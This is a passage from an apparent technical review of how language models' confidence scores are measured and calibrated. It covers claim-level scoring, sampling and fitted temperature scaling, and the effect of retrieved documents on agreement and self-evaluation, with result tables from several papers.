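| Answers | 0.200 | 0.262 | 0.589 | 0.145 | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.239 | 0.202 | 0.545 | 0.122 | 0.501 |

Training on answers made the model easier to assess, raising the correlation for agreement from 0.480 to 0.589, but barely changed its average mark. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, though Huang and colleagues' experiment didn't test what caused the increase.

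The correlation for self-evaluation fell from 0.181 to 0.136 after training on grades alone. With 500 questions, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so the drop could easily be chance. Still, 1,800 examples of good grading weren't enough to make this model a good judge of its own answers. Adding the reference answers helped more, perhaps because a model needs to know the facts to grade them.

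### From whole answers to single claims

A distribution shows how much of an answer is likely to be wrong, but not which part. Finding that part requires a separate score for each statement. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced a simple way to get these scores in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and sampled 20 more passages on each subject. They then used ChatGPT to judge whether each sample supported each sentence of the original. If 15 of 20 samples support a sentence, its confidence is 0.75.

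Human annotators marked the 1,908 sentences for accuracy. The ChatGPT scores, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.783 with the human marks, compared with at most 0.578 for GPT-3's own token probabilities. An entailment classifier, which needs much less computation than ChatGPT, reached 0.741. Even a crude version that scored each sentence by its rarest word among the samples reached 0.647. Four samples were almost as good as 20, with a correlation of 0.765. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.859, which gives some idea of how much information the samples lack.

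But a sentence is often too large a unit to score. The annotators found minor inaccuracies in 33.1% of the sentences, and a single score doesn't show which part of a sentence to trust. In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 split answers into individual facts. Each fact received a confidence score, a correctness score based on web searches, and a score for its relevance to the question.

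F-ECE, their measure of calibration, compares two averages over a whole answer: the model's confidence in each fact, and each fact's correctness multiplied by its relevance. Errors within an answer can therefore cancel out. If a model gives a confidence of 0 to a true fact and 1 to a false one, and both are relevant, the two averages are 0.5 and the gap is zero. The relevance weighting also makes a model look overconfident when it is rightly certain of a true fact that has little to do with the question. Sorting individual facts into bins by confidence, as in ordinary ECE, avoids both problems.

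Yuan and colleagues also found that confidence in whole answers was distributed much like confidence in the most certain fact of each answer, which suggests that a few high-confidence facts can hide low-confidence ones. But the pattern depended on the method. On ASQA, average stated confidence was higher for whole answers (0.857) than for single facts (0.818), but agreement was lower for whole answers (0.846) than for facts (0.891).

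Models then rewrote their low-confidence facts using the high-confidence ones as a guide. The five models caught between 0.15% and 31% of their errors. Splitting an answer into facts doesn't help with a false claim that the model is sure of.

### Which claim score works best

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many of these methods on the same answers. Five models wrote biographies of 500 people and facts about 400 subjects in science and geography. A language model split each answer into about 25 claims, and the team tested four main ways to score them:

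- **Direct check.** An entailment classifier estimates the probability that each of ten other samples supports the claim, and the score is the average.
- **Graph.** The software collects the claims from all the samples, links each claim to the samples that support it, and measures how central the claim is in the resulting network.
- **Questions.** A model turns the claim into a question, answers it several times, and the software measures whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues had used this approach with semantic entropy.
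- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a confidence for each claim.

The table gives the AUROC for claims in the biographies, using the best version of the graph and question methods for each model.

| Model | Direct check | Graph | Questions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
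| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The direct check is the best choice for most users, because it nearly matches the graph method with far fewer model calls. With ten samples, it needs about 11 extra calls per answer, compared with 31 for the graph and roughly 175 for the questions. Five samples are usually enough, since using more improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. On the science and geography answers, the direct check's AUROC was lower, at 0.67 to 0.72, but it still ranked claims better than stated confidence did.

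The question method does badly partly because many of its questions have several right answers. A model might turn the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she has had several professions. A narrower question, such as whether she was an actor, reveals the answer.

Agreement also worked better when samples that didn't mention a claim counted against it. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, checking whether the samples supported a claim gave a higher AUROC than checking whether they avoided contradicting it. A model that invents a detail in one answer may leave it out of the next. But this rule also gives low confidence to true details that the model doesn't always mention, as the Tarlac answer shows.

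Claims were easier to score than sentences. For the biographies, the direct check had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72 on sentences. One false claim makes a sentence wrong, so only 35% to 53% of the sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims.

The claim scores work better for ranking claims than as probabilities. On the biographies, the direct check had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15, and most of the other methods did worse. Users can raise accuracy by deleting the lowest-scoring claims. Deleting half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised the share that were correct from 0.72 to about 0.90, but it also removed about 27 true claims for every 23 false ones. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the shortened answer can seem more trustworthy than it is, because the reader no longer sees what was doubtful. Marking the doubtful claims instead of deleting them would avoid both problems.

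### Adjusting claim scores with marked examples

A user who has marked examples can combine several confidence signals and calibrate the result. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored each claim as a weighted average of how often it appeared across samples and the confidence score it received in a checking step. They used marked examples to choose the weight, then rescaled the average to match the observed accuracy.

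For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, this gave almost perfectly calibrated scores, with an ECE of 0.006 and all the weight on frequency. But the scores were mediocre at picking out errors, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765 for ordinary token probabilities.

On TruthfulQA, the same method had an ECE of 0.412, apparently because its confidence scores were too low. The average error rate, as the system went from answering only its most confident cases to answering all of them, was 0.002. The ranking can't account for such a low rate, because its AUROC of 0.370 was worse than chance, so almost all the claims must have counted as correct. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the large ECE to false claims that GPT-4o makes with confidence, but so few claims counted as false that the result is weak evidence about how claim scores handle misconceptions.

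### Right answers with wrong support

Claim scores can also reveal mistakes in the support for a correct answer. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that require combining two or three facts, such as whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. A model can correctly answer "Kurosawa" while giving the wrong year for his award. A score for the answer alone would rightly be high, so it would not reveal the mistake.

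The team had models write each supporting fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which makes facts from different samples easy to match. On 1,000 Japanese questions, the frequency of a fact among ten samples had an ECE of 0.107 to 0.190 across three models, compared with 0.297 to 0.508 for stated confidence. Using scores for individual facts to detect correct answers with faulty support gave an AUROC of up to 0.84.

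### Training models to score their own claims

Sampling ten long answers takes a lot of compute, so a model that wrote reliable confidence scores as it answered would be more practical. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that the obvious training method, rewarding the model for both accuracy and calibration, makes it overconfident. As the model gets more claims right, the easiest way to increase its reward is to give every claim a high confidence. The reward also compares whole replies that make different claims, so differences in content obscure differences in calibration.

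The model trained for calibration and accuracy in separate stages. In the calibration stage, it trained on pairs of replies with identical claims but different confidences, and learned to prefer the reply whose confidences matched the facts. In the accuracy stage, each correct claim added 0.4 points and each false one subtracted 0.6, so adding a claim raised the expected score only if its chance of being right was above 60%. This reward applied only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence figures.

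Training raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. The confidence scores improved on FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, where the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 and the ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676 and the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189, so the model's confidence in each claim became a slightly worse guide to whether it was true.

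## How temperature changes the scores

Adjusting the temperature takes less compute than training a model to change its confidence scores. Papers use the term "temperature scaling" for two procedures. Huang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which alters the replies the model writes and therefore how often they agree. Lamb and colleagues used questions with known answers to choose a temperature at which the model's probabilities match its accuracy. They credit this second procedure, fitted temperature scaling, to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

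### The formula

At each step, a model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature T has the same effect as raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

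| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Second token | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Third token | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose these tokens are three possible answers, and the model's top answer is right on 70% of such questions. At a temperature of 1, 70% of samples give the top answer, so agreement matches accuracy. At 0.5, 91% of samples give the top answer, but it is still right only 70% of the time. Pretraining fits the probabilities at a temperature of 1, so that is the natural setting for a pretrained model. Samples from post-trained models often agree more than the models' accuracy justifies, and a higher temperature may correct this.

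### What temperature can and can't reorder

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only flatten or sharpen the preferences a model already has. It never changes how tokens rank by probability at a given step, but it can change which questions get low confidence scores.

Take one question with two possible answers, at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another with a top answer at 0.5 and fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 1, the model looks more confident on the first question. At 0.5, the top answers become:

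0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.98

Lowering the temperature can reverse the order of two questions' agreement scores, because it almost eliminates many weak competing answers but leaves a single strong one. The AUROC of an agreement score can therefore rise or fall when the temperature changes.

Even the majority answer can change. If a model could write "Saturn" in six ways with a probability of 0.1 each, and "Jupiter" in one way with a probability of 0.4, then Saturn wins with 60% of the samples. At a temperature of 0.5, Jupiter wins with 73%. (Both examples treat each reply as a single token. In longer replies, temperature acts at every step.)

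Rescaling finished scores is different. A common formula turns a confidence c into:

c^(1/T) ÷ (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55. The answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If temperature scaling improves a score's AUROC, it must have been applied to the tokens and not just to the final scores.

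### Sampling at different temperatures

Sampling at a temperature of 0 is the same as greedy decoding, so every question gets an agreement score of 1. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes this consistency as trivial. Because the score is the same for every question, it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Very high temperatures produce nonsense. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts. For most models, the share of valid outputs stayed flat up to 1.5 and collapsed above it, though for a few it had already fallen at 1.5. Long replies probably break down more easily than short ones. If each token had a 0.1% chance of derailing the reply, a ten-token reply would stay coherent 99% of the time, but a thousand-token reply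 only 37% of the time.

Huang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of Llama 2 13B from 0.2 to 1. All their calibration measures improved consistently as the temperature rose, but the model's performance improved and then got worse. The temperature that gives the best confidence scores may therefore not give the best answers. One solution is to generate the answer at a low temperature and the comparison samples at a higher one, as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy.

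Agreement can depend strongly on temperature. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* ran a larger sweep on an 8-billion-parameter model post-trained to forecast events, sampling ten replies to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature rose, agreement fell steadily from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, then declined. Average agreement therefore went from far above the accuracy of a single reply to below it, mostly while accuracy stayed the same.

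An agreement of 0.6 means little unless the temperature is known. A cutoff chosen at one temperature shouldn't be used at another, and two models sampled at different temperatures can't be compared by their average agreement.

### Effects on self-evaluation

The forecasting model's stated confidence stayed near 50% while agreement fell by more than half, which left the model overconfident throughout, with an ECE of 0.110 to 0.150. This stability makes stated confidence easier to compare across settings, but it also means changing the sampling temperature won't correct the overconfidence.

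A test on a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family suggests why. Its stated confidence was nearly the same whether it reasoned first or had to answer at once, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two. If stated confidence barely depends on the reasoning, varying the reasoning by raising the temperature should have little effect on it. This may not apply to models like the version of DeepSeek R1 described earlier, whose stated confidence became much more informative after it reasoned.

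The effect of temperature on P(True) depends on how the user obtains the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) computes it directly from the logits of the next token, adding together variants such as "True" and "TRUE". This judgement involves no sampling, so the sampling temperature affects only which answers the model judges. When the verdict is a choice between two tokens, applying a temperature to it only rescales the score, which can improve calibration but can't change the ranking.

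Temperature matters when the user estimates P(True) by sampling the verdict repeatedly. A model with a P(True) of 0.9 would answer "True" in about 90% of samples at a temperature of 1, 99% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. Repeated grading has the same problem. At a temperature of 0, Huang and colleagues' ten grades for an answer would be identical, which would put all the confidence on one level.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that evaluate answers. Calibration was worst at temperature 0 and, for most models, best at 0.7. That value is a reasonable starting point for sampled judgements, but the forecasting results show that it may not suit other models or scores.

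### Fitting a temperature to known answers

To fit a temperature, a tester takes questions with known answers and finds the T that minimizes the average loss on the correct answers. The loss is −ln p, as in pretraining, but the model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 but is right only 75 times. Its average loss is:

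0.75 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.25 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.65

At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.56. No other temperature gives a lower loss, because the confidence now matches the accuracy.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a single temperature adjustment on models post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. The same value worked on all three tests, which suggests that this post-training had mostly exaggerated the models' preferences without erasing the differences between strong and weak ones.

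They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the scores in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. In the example above, suppose the model was right on 90% of the easier questions and 60% of the harder ones, but gave 0.9 on both. A temperature of 2 would make the average score correct but leave the model underconfident on the easier questions and overconfident on the harder ones. Models in 2026 have generally had much more reinforcement learning than those tested in 2022, so adjusting the temperature may not work as well for them.

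A fitted temperature can also fail when conditions change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clear images and applied it to degraded ones. The ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clear images and improved in most other conditions, but it rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on very dark images. The original score was nearly constant. At that temperature, a constant 0.90, for example, becomes 0.99. This increase improves calibration on images the model almost always reads correctly, but worsens overconfidence on images it usually gets wrong.

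### A detailed test on short answers

Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted to individual tokens would also improve agreement between whole answers. This wasn't certain, because the fitting procedure doesn't take semantic clusters into account. They used three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Ministral, a Mistral model) on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer with each question. In the paper, "base" means a post-trained model at a temperature of 1, without recalibration, rather than a pretrained model.

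For each dataset, they fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions, chose the settings on another 2,000 and tested the result on 2,000 more. They then sampled ten replies per question at the fitted temperature and grouped them by meaning. They compared this with fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5, which earlier work on semantic entropy had used, and with two more flexible methods:

- **Adaptive temperature scaling** trains a small extra network to choose a different temperature for each token position.
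- **Platt scaling** gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, which it applies to the logits.

The next table gives the calibration error of the majority share, measured like ECE but with an equal number of answers in each bin.

| Model and dataset | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | Adaptive | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
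| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.204 | 0.170 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
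| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.090 |

On the two datasets without a passage, fitting the temperature removed about three-fifths to five-sixths of the calibration error found at a temperature of 1. On SQuAD, it made calibration slightly worse for Llama and Qwen and clearly worse for Mistral. The models answered about 95% of those questions correctly and were already well calibrated, so making their replies more varied probably pushed the agreement between replies below accuracy.

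Fitting also improved how well the entropy of the clusters separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUROCs for Qwen:

| Dataset | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | Adaptive | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.839 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 0.579 | 0.665 |

The largest gain was on SQuAD, where calibration didn't improve. At a temperature of 1, the model probably gave ten matching replies to many of the questions, which left their scores tied. A higher temperature can break these ties because the model may vary its replies to questions where it had a plausible second choice.

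Part of the gain could come from changes in the answers, since the team took each answer from the most confident cluster, and a new temperature can change which cluster that is. They also ran a version that used greedy decoding for the answer, which gives the same reply at any temperature. The AUROC on SQuAD still rose from 0.590 to 0.707, a smaller but substantial improvement.

Fitting the temperature didn't always help. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of the majority share fell from 0.748 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.728 at the fitted temperature. Llama's Brier score rose from 0.051 to 0.067 on SQuAD, where better ranking didn't make up for worse calibration, but fell from 0.358 to 0.200 on Natural Questions.

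Fitting the temperature also made the choice of score matter more. At fixed temperatures, the seven scores computed from each set of clusters were almost interchangeable, with correlations above 0.9, but at the fitted temperature some correlations fell to about 0.65. Even so, the calibration method affected the results more than the choice of score did.

### A puzzle in the results

The fitted temperatures for the majority share were all above 1, from 1.09 to 2.41. This makes sense for overconfident models, because a higher temperature reduces agreement. But on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, calibration was much better at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overconfident models.

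Qwen's results on Natural Questions are odd because they suggest that average agreement fell when the temperature was halved, though it should have risen. The model answered about 33% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its calibration error was 0.487, which suggests that average agreement was around 0.8. At 0.5, the error was 0.319, so average agreement can't have been much above 0.65 unless accuracy rose sharply.

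Lamb and colleagues don't explain this. The improvement from a temperature of 1 to the fitted value is easier to trust because it goes in the direction the formula predicts. The results at 0.5 aren't a good reason to prefer a low temperature until someone reproduces them.

### Why a single temperature beat more flexible methods

Lamb and colleagues argue that the flexible methods learn to fit the wrong tokens. Most tokens are common words and punctuation, which carry little of an answer's meaning. Adaptive temperature scaling can lower its training loss by adjusting the temperature for these tokens, without making the probabilities of important words such as names more reliable. It often reached a training loss near zero but did worse on new questions. The single temperature had a higher training loss but gave better confidence scores.

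Another weakness of Platt scaling is that it can change how tokens rank by probability, which a single temperature can't do. Because it adjusts each token separately, it can make a common word more probable than the name that answers the question.

This explanation fits the results but may not hold for other tasks. The study covers only short answers that are clearly right or wrong, and most of their tokens matter. A long answer contains more filler and more places for a high temperature to cause errors. Qwen's fitted temperature of 2.41 on Natural Questions is well above the temperature at which most models in the earlier sweep stopped producing valid outputs.

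Fitting also requires logits and questions with known answers. It should take far fewer than 60,000 examples to fit a single number, but those examples have to resemble the questions the model will answer. Mistral's fitted temperature for the majority share was 1.70 on Natural Questions and 1.09 on SQuAD, so a value fitted on one dataset could work poorly on another.

### When users can't set the temperature

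Some recent models don't let users change the sampling temperature. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports. OpenRouter ignores any value the user sends, and it gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. This could mislead someone testing the effect of temperature, because the requests would succeed but any difference between the settings would be due to chance.

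OpenAI's restriction is easier to notice because an unsupported temperature returns an error. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the error for a temperature of 0.2, which lists 1 as the only supported value. A user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off.

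Users of these models can still measure agreement at the default temperature and then use marked answers to correct the scores. The rescaling formula isn't well suited to this because it leaves a score of 1 unchanged at any temperature, and the unanimous answers that get this score are often the ones that most need correcting. Replacing each level of agreement with the accuracy observed at that level works better. If 85% of the unanimous marked answers were right, unanimous answers get a score of 0.85.

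This can make the scores well calibrated on similar questions, but all the unanimous answers still have the same score. Separating them requires more information, which can come from rewording the questions, shuffling the options or asking the model to evaluate its answers.

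## How source documents change the scores

Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can make answers more accurate, but it changes what the confidence scores measure.

An outdated source document can raise agreement between replies while making the answer wrong. For example, without a document, a model asked ten times which planet has the most known moons might correctly name Saturn in eight replies, for an agreement score of 0.8. If the prompt includes an old article that puts Jupiter first, all ten replies may name Jupiter, which raises the score to 1. Self-evaluation can also give the wrong answer a high score, because the model may only check whether the article supports it.

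Suppose a model always follows the passage it receives, and the passages are right 70% of the time. Agreement is then 1 on every question, so the ECE is 0.3 and the AUROC is 0.5. High agreement is misleading when a passage is irrelevant or wrong, but it does no harm if the passages are nearly always right, as on SQuAD, where Lamb and colleagues' models were already well calibrated.

### Early tests with relevant documents

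Kadavath and colleagues tested whether giving their trained model a document would change its estimate of how likely it was to answer a question correctly. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average estimate across TriviaQA questions. Shorter articles raised it more, probably because the answer was easier to find.

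In a test on GSM8K math problems, the model detected irrelevant hints better than false ones. Hints taken from a different problem lowered its confidence estimate. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower estimates than correct hints did, but they still partly fooled the model.

Huang and colleagues tested how documents affect agreement on ASQA, but didn't test self-evaluation. They gave two models no documents, documents on the same topic as the question, or documents containing the answer.

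| Model | Documents | Average mark | Correlation | ECE-M | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.513 | 0.480 | 0.159 | 0.036 |
| Llama 2 13B | Same topic | 0.596 | 0.390 | 0.148 | 0.306 |
| Llama 2 13B | With the answer | 0.658 | 0.495 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 0.726 | 0.305 | 0.267 | 0.584 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Same topic | 0.648 | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.682 |
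| GPT-3.5-turbo | With the answer | 0.758 | 0.270 | 0.249 | 0.728 |

Documents containing the answer improved both models' answers but had mixed effects on their confidence scores. Llama's correlation barely changed and its ECE-M got worse, while GPT-3.5's ECE-M improved and its correlation fell. Most of the changes in correlation are small enough to be due to chance, and even the largest, Llama's drop from 0.480 to 0.390 with documents on the same topic, is borderline.

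The selective F1 figures are harder to interpret because the paper's main results give higher no-document scores, 0.475 for Llama and 0.767 for GPT-3.5, although the other no-document figures match this table. The two sets of results may use different confidence cutoffs. If the higher scores are the right comparison, documents lowered selective F1 in every case. Llama also scored lower with documents containing the answer than with documents merely on the topic, which is odd because selective F1 is usually higher for a model that writes more good answers.

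The abstract of the paper's first version lists relevant documents among the ways to improve calibration, but the second version's abstract omits them, which fits the results better.

### Agreement rises even with irrelevant documents

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, ran a larger test with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 3,000 questions from each of three factual datasets and sampled ten answers per question. Some prompts contained passages from ordinary search software, and others contained passages that the team had chosen for being relevant or irrelevant. One of their uncertainty measures is 1 minus the average similarity between the sampled answers, so it converts directly into agreement. These are the average similarities on PopQA:

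| Model | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

An irrelevant document made Mistral's answers almost as similar to each other as a relevant one did. Refusals may explain part of this, because ten refusals agree with each other. Llama's results fit this explanation. On questions where its answer stayed the same, an irrelevant document slightly lowered the similarity, from 0.74 to 0.69, so the overall rise in Llama's similarity must have come from questions where its answer changed. It therefore makes sense to count refusals separately when measuring agreement in a RAG system.

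Soudani and colleagues also proposed five rules, which they call axioms, for how confidence should change when a system adds a document. The rules assume that the document is true. A model's confidence should rise if it keeps an answer that the document supports and fall if it keeps one that the document contradicts. The next table shows how the similarity between Llama's answers on PopQA changed. The first four rows use passages from Contriever, a search program, and the last row uses irrelevant passages.

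| Effect on the answer | Desired change in confidence | Similarity without document | Similarity with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | Rise | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Stays wrong | Fall | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Wrong becomes right | Rise | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Right becomes wrong | Fall | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Stays the same, document irrelevant | No change | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Agreement rose in all of the first four cases, including the two where it should have fallen. It is still of some use for ranking answers within a RAG system, since right answers had slightly higher agreement than wrong ones. But a cutoff of 0.8 chosen without documents would now screen out few errors. With these passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.64 on PopQA, 0.67 on Natural Questions and 0.73 on TriviaQA. Across the study, AUROC often fell when the team added documents, except when they added a passage they knew was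 relevant.

### Misleading passages

Search software often returns passages that support a wrong answer. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge the top ten passages for about 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. Depending on the search system, both judges labeled 20.3% to 35.0% of the passages misleading. Adding a reranker, which reorders the results by how closely they match the question, raised this share every time. A passage can match the question closely and still give the wrong answer.

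The team then had Llama 3.1 8B answer from each passage separately and measured the entropy of its first answer token, which indicates how much sampled answers would vary at that point. The entropy averaged 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for the others. The difference is small, and the others include passages with no useful information, so these averages don't show that false passages make the model more certain than true ones.

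Low entropy seems to offer little protection against misleading passages. Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy led to a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice. It still gave better answers than using the top search result, raising average word overlap with the reference answers from 0.477 to 0.515, probably because it avoided passages that contained no answer.

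A false document may have a different effect when other documents contradict it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) replaced one retrieved document with a false one and used semantic entropy to score each document's influence on the answer. When the answer was wrong, the false document had the highest score 86% of the time and was always in the top three. The method assumes that a false document makes the model less certain, whereas Hsu and colleagues found that it made their model slightly more certain. The difference may arise because their model read each passage alone, with nothing to contradict it. Because the 86% covers only answers already known to be wrong, it shows that the method can trace an error to its source but doesn't show that it can detect errors.

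### Enough information or correct information

A model that can decline to answer makes a yes-or-no judgment of its own confidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether false passages undermine that judgment in three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. For 532 questions, software replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one. For example, in a passage that answered who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". Each prompt contained the altered passage, four others without the answer, and an instruction to decline if the model didn't have enough information.

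When all five passages lacked the answer, the models answered no more than 1% of the questions. With the false passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether they had enough information lowered the average only to 37.8%.

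Setiawan concludes that such prompts make models check whether the information is sufficient, not whether it is correct. This is partly because the models were instructed to use only the passages provided, so a model that repeated the false name was following instructions. The models also answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages, so in most cases they probably didn't know enough to recognize the falsehood.

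*Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models declined to answer less often when they had documents, and that they often gave wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information.

### Self-evaluation with retrieved passages

Stated confidence is also poorly calibrated in RAG systems built on small models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*NOVA*, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets. With ordinary search results, the average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. They didn't test the same questions without passages, so it's unclear how much of the error came from retrieval.

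A controlled test on two of the models gives clearer evidence. The team supplied a correct passage, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, calibration and discrimination got worse, but the models' average confidence hardly changed. When the extra passages were merely related to the question or irrelevant, average confidence rose. The models apparently treated more text as more evidence, even when it didn't help answer the question.

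P(True) did no better. In a broader test with mixtures of useful and unhelpful passages, its average AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.59 across the four models, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for stated confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) was worse than chance.

Models that run their own searches can have the same problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: one without search, one whose prompt allowed it to search, and one trained with reinforcement learning to search. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the changes.

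| Dataset | No search | Prompted to search | Trained to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |

Search raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% for the trained version, but the model also became more confident in the answers it still got wrong. In a parallel test on math problems, letting the model run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest the results differ because search results are noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. This is plausible, but the two tests differ in subject as well as tool, so we can't separate their effects.

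### Checking the evidence separately

One way to correct an agreement score is to measure how well the document supports the answer. Soudani and colleagues multiply the original uncertainty by a factor based on three numbers between 0 and 1:

adjusted uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05e − 0.05s₁ − 0.90s₂) × original uncertainty

Here e measures whether the model gives the same answer with and without the document. The other two numbers measure how well the document supports the answer given without it (s₁) and the answer given with it (s₂). In the version that worked best, a small fact-checking model supplied s₁ and s₂.

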